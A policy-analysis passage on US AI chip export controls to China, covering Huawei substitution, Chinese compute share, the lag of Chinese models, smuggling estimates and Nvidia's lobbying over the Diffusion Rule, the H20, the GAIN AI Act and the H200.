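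Nvidia's best evidence that bans speed up substitution comes from software. According to Shan and Patel, DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own, so each supplies what the other lacks. Epoch AI, whose output estimates support the case for denying chips to China, similarly argues that controls push work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, which exposes faults that Huawei can then fix. Nvidia used to get some of this help from DeepSeek. According to ifeng, the investor Kai-Fu Lee has said that Huang once visited DeepSeek for technical advice and that its engineers suggested changes to Nvidia's chip designs, apparently around 2024.

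It is uncertain how much of DeepSeek's work for Huawei resulted from American controls, because Beijing was pressing for the same thing. Shan and Patel mention both pressures. Huxiu notes that Nvidia has told investors its difficulties in China are helping competitors win customers and developers. That warning is a little more credible than a speech in Washington, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading shareholders, but Nvidia didn't separate the effects of American and Chinese rules.

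### Countries where Huawei has little to sell

Companies selling American chips in Brazil or Malaysia don't face a government that wants to replace those chips, and for now they face little Chinese competition. Xu said Huawei could not come close to meeting demand at home and had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported the same decision in September.

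Huawei is still pursuing foreign markets. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says the company is exploring Malaysia and Egypt, and TechNode reported in December that its cloud business had begun offering Ascend 950 computing to customers overseas. Renting out compute lets Huawei build a presence abroad with few chips, but the amount it supplies would have to be small. If a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output went to foreign customers, they would get the equivalent of 88,000 H100s, compared with the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship worldwide.

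This evidence partly supports the case for selling to third countries. American companies can win those customers, and early sales may keep them if CUDA makes switching expensive. But Nvidia's warning that buyers will turn to Huawei if Washington makes them wait is hard to believe while Huawei has almost no chips to ship. Most buyers would have to wait anyway or buy from another American company.

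The rule of November 2026 will test this. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. If Huawei's cloud business wins many of those customers in 2027, Nvidia's warning will look much more credible. Huawei also plans to launch two new Ascend chips that year, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), but it will need memory for them.

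The risk grows towards 2030. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would still be far less than Nvidia makes, but it could leave some for export. Selling chips to China could bring the competition sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that large H200 sales would let Chinese companies build data centres around the world that compete with American ones.

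### The missing comparison

A proper test would need several years in which Chinese companies could freely choose between current American and Chinese chips, but there has been no such period. Before 2022 Huawei had little to offer, and since then one government or the other has usually restricted that choice. Nobody can observe how quickly Huawei's CANN software would have improved without American restrictions on sales, or how many Ascend chips Chinese companies would have bought if Beijing had not intervened.

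Huawei's shortage also makes its sales a poor measure of buyers' preferences, because when a chipmaker sells everything it makes, its sales depend on its capacity. The orders that companies such as ByteDance place when both suppliers have stock would be much better evidence, but those orders are private.

DeepSeek may eventually provide a smaller test. Its software for serving customers now runs on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, so it could move that work back to Nvidia fairly easily if Washington and Beijing both allowed large sales again. A return would suggest that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips only because it couldn't get better ones, and that sales can still slow the switch to Chinese chips. If it stayed with Huawei, licences would probably have come too late to keep it dependent on Nvidia, at least for serving customers.

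## Does withholding chips slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of withholding chips care less about whose chips Chinese developers use than about how many they have. They expect the restrictions to leave Chinese developers short of compute and Chinese models further behind American ones than they would be if Washington allowed the sales. There is plenty of evidence of a shortage. The prediction about models is harder to check, because nobody can observe how large the gap would be if the sales were allowed.

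### How much of the world's compute China has

The answer depends on whether one counts chips by owner, location or user. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the leading AI chips' combined computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts by location, using customs records and figures for Chinese production, and finds that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

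Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's percentages imply that Chinese companies had bought or made about 1.2 million more by legal means, and that the world had about 22 million. China's share is then:

1.2 ÷ 22 ≈ 5.5% without the smuggled chips

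(1.2 + 0.66) ÷ 22 ≈ 8.5% with them

People often quote 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, credits those figures to Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that its Chinese data covered only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds. The estimates differ by a factor of three, but none puts China near parity with the United States.

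Counts of China's AI chips by owner or by location miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Cloud providers that track these rentals do not publish the figures and probably do not share them with the US government, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*, 2026). Before BIS restricted these rentals, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later.

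These two estimates are roughly consistent, though both may draw on the same public counts. Adding Huawei's expected 2026 output to the stock at the end of 2025 gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents inside China, so another million abroad would be a little over a quarter of the total.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18, 2026, two days after BIS released its rule on data centres abroad, "It sets everyone back in China." He said reduced access to compute could make a future version of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model, take longer to develop. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data centre target. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and regain its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development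 slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Caixin reported in *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) that DeepSeek's users began running into limits on its chat service on November 15. BIS released its rule the next day, so the rule did not cause DeepSeek's shortage of computing power. A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. He expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

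These warnings are good evidence that losing rented chips hurts. A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for slow growth, but the warnings went to investors, and Tencent has little to gain in Beijing by admitting how much it relies on American hardware. The warnings are weaker evidence about the earlier controls, because Tencent and Alibaba had partly avoided those by renting chips.

Beijing is also responsible for some of the shortage. According to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite, it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong. Nvidia's Chinese revenue for the quarter would cover only about 80,000, so companies may have ordered most of the chips without receiving them. Still, if the 600,000 figure is roughly right, Beijing turned away chips equivalent to more than half of Huawei's output for the year.

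### How far behind Chinese models are

To express a gap in months, evaluators look for the older American model that performs about as well as the newest Chinese one. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

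1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates both numbers from the pattern of successes and failures, then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4's nearest American equivalent was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

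In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, too close to the maximum to show a gap. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI has a stake in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

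Other evaluators get broadly similar results. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, quotes its results. Two of the comparisons below are between open-weight and closed models. Open-weight models are a fair stand-in for Chinese ones because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

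| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking only (AISI, in Import AI) | first half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |

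Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These percentages don't convert into months, and they shrink whenever both countries' models approach the top of a test.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave mixed evidence in July 2026 on whether China had caught up with American AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms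 Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, while some American models came close to 90. K3 also did much worse than the leading American models at hacking.

The gap therefore depends on the task, and four to nine months is a fair range for broad ability. The upper end comes partly from forecasts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that after the November restrictions the lag could be nine months, and Parekh also describes the American lead as growing to nine months from an earlier three to six.

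China's models are closer to the frontier than its share of compute would suggest. Counted by location, America has about seven times as much compute as China. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a sevenfold advantage should give a lead of about 17 months. An actual lead of seven months would correspond to an advantage of only 2.2 times. The lead is smaller than expected partly because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing developers. Published research and distillation probably help China too.

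### How much the controls have leaked

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted the doubtful cases and assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave 700,000. It combined the two results into its estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

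The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In addition, two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and the courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but Epoch AI's market calculation uses some of that work, so the two estimates are not independent.

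Nanos and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, base their figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips on the fact that factories ship more AI chips than known data centres outside China have installed. The public evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China records importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan records sending to China.

Most of that mismatch could have arisen without smuggling. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are first shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes lawfully through another country counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. The high prices of servers that arrive through Malaysia and Indonesia are better evidence of smuggling, and their average price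 jumped in 2026. But customs records don't identify the chips inside a server or show whether Washington had licensed them.

The public figures also cover only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly 0.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips, or about 0.65 gigawatts. The two total a little over one gigawatt. The rest depends on private data from SemiAnalysis, whose estimate is plausible but on the high side.

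Epoch AI drew a more cautious conclusion from its own check of trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls this gap "consistent with" smuggling.

Smuggling and rented compute weaken the claim that the controls worked. If a third of the compute inside China at the end of 2025 had arrived illegally, and Chinese companies could rent a great deal more, then Washington never withheld most of the compute it meant to withhold. Supporters who credit the controls with America's lead have to explain how controls with such large gaps produced it.

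For the same reason, Chinese successes don't show that a tight control would fail. Suppose that smuggled and rented chips together made up 44 percent of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2026, as the estimates above imply. Removing them would set China back by about five months at Amodei's rate of progress:

log(1 ÷ 0.56) ÷ log(4) ≈ 0.42 years

That would nearly double the present gap. But the case for a tight control needs evidence that Washington can enforce it, and four years of experience are not encouraging.

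### "Whack-a-Chip" and what happened next

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) called export controls on hardware futile. Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, a strong open-weight model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China. To make up for the slow chips, Tencent had the model use only some of its parameters for each token, do much of its arithmetic with lower-precision numbers, and spread its data across many linked chips. The paper concluded that better software can overcome any limit on chip performance.

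They probably underestimated what the limit cost Tencent. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but it does only about 15 percent as much arithmetic, which matters most in training. By Epoch AI's count, China spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got the equivalent of 220,000 H100s. That is about $80,000 for each H100's worth of arithmetic, well over twice the price of an H100. The limit worked somewhat like a tax on Chinese training, making progress more expensive but not stopping it.

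American developers can use the same efficient methods on more and better hardware. Google developed the shorter number format, and Microsoft wrote the software that Tencent used to divide the model among its chips. Gupta and colleagues compared Hunyuan-Large with other open-weight models, not with the best closed ones.

Later events supported part of their argument. DeepSeek released R1 two months after Hunyuan-Large. IFP's *The H20 Problem* replies that DeepSeek trained on American chips it had bought legally because Washington was slow to restrict them, which makes R1 evidence against slow rules more than against controls themselves. After Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in about three months, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Epoch AI cites.

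The controls have hindered Chinese AI developers, who have partly offset the effect. Calling the controls "futile" therefore goes too far. The American lead persisted through 2025, China's share of the world's chips fell, and Chinese companies now tell investors that a lack of chips is delaying their models.

### Why the gap can't be credited to the controls alone

Epoch AI's series on the model gap begins in 2023, after Washington imposed the first controls, so it cannot be used to compare the gap before and after them. Several other factors have affected the gap since then, some widening it and others narrowing it.

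Chinese developers also have less money than American ones, which widens the gap. The Next Web reported that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Chinese developers would therefore own fewer chips even if Washington allowed every sale. The controls may partly explain the low revenue, since a company that limits its users' chats because it lacks chips also limits its sales.

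Talent, efficient methods and distillation narrow the gap. China produces 23 percent of the world's AI publications, more than any other country. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's model. One possible reason is that Claude refuses many hacking requests, which leaves less for a competitor to copy. But a model trained with too little compute could have the same weakness.

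Chinese chips also narrow the gap, though so far mostly for running finished models. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had a new SenseTime model running on their hardware the day it was released in November, according to an article in the state-run *Global Times* (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*).

The November 2026 rule could provide a better test than any before it, because it could cut off about 30 percent of Chinese companies' compute at once. By the same arithmetic, losing all of that should set them back about three months. BIS will license some of the rentals, and existing data centres have until February 2027, so any effect should appear in models released later that year. However, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that American developers began cracking down on distillation at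 the same time. If the gap widens to nine months, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from chips.

### Whether a slower Chinese industry makes anyone safer

The best evidence that delay improves security comes from hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. Even so, AISI warns that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

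K3 failed in all 41 tries at the most dangerous task in the tests, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models succeeded in 20 on average. That gap gives defenders who have the stronger models several months to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. The delay benefits people in every country that uses the same software, including China.

Withholding chips does less to slow uses that need few of them. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, argues that advanced chips power the surveillance of religious and ethnic minorities and of dissidents in China. That is a serious moral reason not to supply them. But a police force can recognise faces with far less compute than a frontier model needs, and C4ADS (2026) also found that Chinese universities, most of them with ties to the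 state and the defence industry, were buying restricted chips in small numbers. A control that delays Moonshot by several months may hardly inconvenience those buyers.

The strongest objection is that the delay is temporary, while some of its drawbacks may last. Kok and colleagues report that the November rule has turned Chinese chips from a back-up plan into a priority. If the push for Chinese chips succeeds, Washington will have less to threaten or bargain with in a later crisis. It may also know less about what China is doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without checks on customers, the US government cannot know how China uses its compute. Washington can demand such checks from a data centre in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's chips, but not from a Chinese data centre that runs on Huawei's.

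Critics add that if China is cut off from AI chips made in Taiwan, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories there. This argument is only partly convincing, because the rest of China's economy still needs foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

The effect of a longer American lead on the rest of the world depends largely on how American developers use it. Chip controls leave that choice to the developers, who could test their models more carefully, as Amodei proposes, or use the freedom from competition to take greater risks with more powerful systems.

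On this evidence, the case for withholding chips is strongest when a delay of a few months is enough, for example to repair software before attackers can exploit it. The case is much weaker if the goal is lasting military superiority, which would require a longer lead than the controls have so far helped produce. Rented compute is the hardest case because it gives Chinese developers access to powerful chips but keeps those chips where Washington can still regulate them. BIS could keep some of that control by licensing rentals on the condition that operators report who uses the chips and for what.

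## Did company lobbying change the rules?

Between May 2025 and January 2026, the US government made four decisions that Nvidia wanted. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule, let H20 sales to China resume, kept a bill favouring American chip buyers out of the annual defence law, and opened H200 sales to case-by-case review. Nvidia's critics call this regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, they have to show that policy moved away from the public interest, that Nvidia intended this, and that Nvidia plausibly caused it. Most of the public evidence concerns only Nvidia's role, and much of it shows that a decision followed a meeting.

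### What the companies spent

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter roughly how much they spent and which subjects they raised. Nvidia spent $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence. It spent $1.9 million of that in the third quarter, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. The 2025 reports that LegiList collected for Anthropic total $3.13 million.

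Anthropic overtook Nvidia in lobbying spending in 2026. It spent $1.56 million in the first quarter, against Nvidia's $1.29 million, and nearly $2 million in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined second-quarter spending at $3.17 million, which leaves about $1.2 million for OpenAI. OpenAI also spent less than Anthropic in the first quarter, although it was OpenAI's highest-spending quarter until then, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes another sharp rise across the industry in the third quarter.

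These sums are tiny for Nvidia, which at its fiscal 2026 rate took in its whole 2025 lobbying budget in about 12 minutes. They are also a poor measure of effort on chips, because companies don't have to divide the money among subjects. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the unenforced Diffusion Rule alongside health care, energy and children's online safety. In early 2026 Anthropic also raised with lawmakers its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. Companies don't have to disclose which side of a bill they are on, either.

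Totals that outsiders compile may count some spending twice. Legis1 puts Anthropic's cumulative lobbying spending up to September 2025 at $4.94 million. Anthropic's own reports since 2024 add up to exactly that figure, but only if one counts both the original and the amended report for one quarter and adds the fees of three outside firms. A company's own report is supposed to include those fees already, so the real total was probably a little over $3 million.

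One of those firms is Continental Strategy, which has links to Secretary of State Marco Rubio's former chief of staff. Anthropic has reportedly paid it $740,000, but the disclosures that Legis1 summarises confirm only $180,000, for May to September 2025. At that rate the total would have reached about $610,000 by September 2026, so $740,000 is possible if the fee rose. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put the combined payments to Continental and another firm, Aquia, at nearly $1 million since 2023. Aquia had received $620,000 of that by September 2025, so Continental had received less than $380,000 when the newspaper counted. Rubio had wanted tougher technology controls on China for years as a senator, so he needed little persuading.

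The largest lobbying sum comes from CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, an investigation by Isabel Vincent and Josh Boswell published on December 1, 2026. It reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a nearly $10.5 million effort to persuade federal lawmakers to preserve the chip industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long sat on the board. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

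The association reported only $1.82 million of federal lobbying in 2025. At that rate, $10.5 million would take almost six years to spend, so the figure probably covers several years or includes money that the association doesn't report as lobbying. This makes it unsuitable for comparison with Nvidia's annual total. Nvidia says that belonging to a trade association, or even sitting on its board, does not mean that it agrees with the association's positions. That is reasonable for an ordinary member, but less convincing when the company's general counsel helps direct the lobbying.

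Federal disclosures also leave out other kinds of influence. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation and whose agenda includes chip export controls. That gift is four times what Nvidia reported spending on lobbying in 2025.

### The Diffusion Rule

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and the Semiconductor Industry Association pressed the new administration to drop or loosen the Diffusion Rule, while Anthropic asked it to strengthen the rule. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* reported that Nvidia spent almost $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, just after the Biden administration issued the rule. In the same quarter a year earlier, Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each.

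When BIS abandoned the rule in May, it said mainly that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The first complaint was also the industry's, and the second came from those countries. Trump also had his own reasons. He had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the rule's caps would have hindered the deals he was announcing in the Gulf the week BIS acted, which included large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

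Nvidia clearly wanted the rule dropped, and its lobbying may well have helped. But the president was already undoing his predecessor's AI policy and wanted to sell chips in the Gulf, so he would probably have dropped the rule anyway. It is also not obvious that capping chip imports by Poland and Switzerland was in the public interest.

The critics have a better case about what happened next. The administration promised to replace the rule but issued no replacement for eighteen months. That left Southeast Asia open to rentals and smuggling. BIS effectively conceded this gap when it issued its November 2026 rule. If policy moved away from the public interest, it did so through this delay. Nvidia benefited from the delay, but nobody has produced evidence that Nvidia caused it.

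### The H20 and the 15 percent payment

In early April 2025, when the chip industry expected curbs on the H20, Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Within a week the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and the company lost billions of dollars. The dinner won Huang no lasting relief on the H20, though people often cite it as a sign of his influence.

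Huang met Trump again in July, and days later Nvidia announced that the administration would grant licences. Lutnick gave a different explanation for the reversal, saying on CNBC that the administration had made the H20 part of a trade deal over magnets. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets that spring, and American carmakers could not build cars without them. Unlike lobbying, bargaining over magnets explains why officials who had called the H20 a security risk in April released it just as the trade talks made progress.

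Both explanations may be true. A government that needs something to offer Beijing has many options, and Nvidia had argued for three months that allowing H20 sales would give up little. The lobbying could have made the chip one of those options without determining whether Washington would make a trade.

The payment is better documented, because Trump described the negotiation himself. In August he told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20 percent of the Chinese revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15. His account is unusually direct evidence that a chief executive changed a term of export policy, though Trump had just introduced that term. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308.

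The arrangement doesn't look much like the capture that Stigler described, in which an industry gets the government to protect its profits and keeps them, because here the government wanted 15 percent of the sales. It was also legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. The payment would be small, about $9 million, because Nvidia sold only roughly $60 million of H20s under the licences.

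The arrangement gave the government a financial interest in approving sales, which is a problem even if no company lobbied for it. Officials reviewing a licence application are supposed to consider what the buyer could do with the chip, and the Treasury's share has no bearing on that.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored it. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence bill.

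The bill's supporters in industry would have moved up the queue for chips. Microsoft backed the bill publicly, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it also supported it. Anthropic supported the bill too, and its outside firm Aquia reported lobbying on it, according to congress.wiki.

TipRanks' *Nvidia increases attacks on lawmakers pushing AI restrictions, NYT says* summarises a *New York Times* report that Nvidia portrayed the Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers". Nvidia also argued that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve others. That claim is hard to reconcile with Huang's November remark that cloud GPUs were sold out.

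The defence bill attracts proposals like this because Congress passes one every year. The House and the Senate each write a version, and a small group of senior members then settles the differences, largely in private. Both chambers vote on the result as a whole. The negotiators can therefore drop a provision without any member having to vote against it, which makes this stage useful to lobbyists and makes it hard to work out afterwards who had influence.

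Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* reported on December 3, 2025, that lawmakers had dropped the GAIN AI Act at this stage. Huang was at the Capitol that day and told reporters that the Act would hurt the United States even more than the Diffusion Rule.

Of these cases, this one best fits the claim that Nvidia got its way. Nvidia campaigned visibly for a specific aim and won after one chamber had already voted the other way. Money alone can't explain the result, since Amazon and Microsoft each spend far more on federal lobbying than Nvidia. White House officials had also urged Congress to reject the measure, and Republican leaders rarely put something in a defence bill that a Republican president opposes. The important unknown is whether Nvidia persuaded the White House or the White House already agreed. David Sacks had been making much the same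 argument as Huang since the summer, so prior agreement is at least as likely.

Nvidia was also defending the existing policy, so a critic has to show that the bill would have improved it. Banks and Warren thought it would, but the bill would have benefited large American chip buyers first, and it would not have capped how many chips China could eventually have. The dispute over the bill was partly between Nvidia and its biggest customers.

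Nvidia's victory was incomplete. Six weeks later, the H200 rule adopted a version of the bill's central idea by requiring that exports not delay American orders. But the chipmaker itself certifies that it meets the requirement, and the administration can drop the requirement at any time, whereas only Congress could have repealed the Act.

### The H200 decision

Huang met separately with Trump and with Republican senators on one day in December, Brown (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. Technology executives were seeking limited sales of Nvidia's chips abroad at the time, among other policies. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent.

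The timing is only weak evidence that lobbying changed the rules, because Nvidia was in frequent contact with the government. Huang saw Trump often that year. If CBS's sources are right that Teter spoke with officials several times a day, almost every Commerce Department decision about chips came within a day of a conversation with Nvidia, including the decisions Nvidia opposed. Evidence that an official had intended to refuse and changed course after hearing from Nvidia would be much stronger.

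The administration had other reasons to approve the sales. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to a trade truce at the end of October, and chip sales helped to maintain it. Bloomberg reported that officials judged the risk low because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, though it could make few of them. That reasoning resembles Nvidia's argument, so Nvidia may have persuaded the officials.

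Nvidia failed to win approval to sell Blackwell chips, its most valuable request, even when its access was at its best. Trump had said before meeting Xi in October that he might discuss the chips. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Rubio and other senior officials, including Lutnick, advised against the sale, and Trump did not approve it. Lutnick's advice is another reason not to assume that someone who talks to Nvidia every day does what it asks.

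It is hard to show that lobbying moved policy away from the public interest, because there was hardly a settled policy to begin with. Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, describe the administration's approach to AI as driven "more by whim and influence than an articulated set of principles". Policy changed often in 2025, which gave companies many chances to press for what they wanted but also made it harder to show that any one change would not have happened without their lobbying.

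The evidence that Nvidia contributed to the H200 decision is fairly good. Nvidia sought the decision and had the president's attention, and officials gave reasons similar to Nvidia's. There is weaker evidence of capture in the full sense, which would require that the sales harmed American security. Until August 2026, Beijing let in too few chips to affect that security much.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

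Congress responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give it the same kind of say over chip sales to China that it has over arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Brian Mast's version by a large majority in January 2026. In July, Senator Banks got his version into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

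Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by late September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Warren publicly objected to Nvidia's influence and pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would have no part in the negotiations. Anthropic had also reported lobbying on the Act.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two defence bills in mid-October. By then the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee. The Act still had to get through private negotiations, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped a year earlier.

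Letting Congress review chip sales might have less practical effect than one would expect from the lobbying against it. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, because the president can veto the resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If chip sales followed the same procedure, Trump could usually still approve them. But the administration would have to notify Congress first and defend each sale in public. Nvidia would also have to persuade far more people than it does now, which would be reason enough for it to oppose the change.

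### Megaspeed, Huang's resignation and the November rule

Nvidia's position in Washington collapsed within days in November 2026. Reports had raised new questions about whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and about an undisclosed relationship between Huang and one of its former executives. Huang briefly resigned as chief executive, and the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Because they are in the minority, they can't compel testimony on their own.

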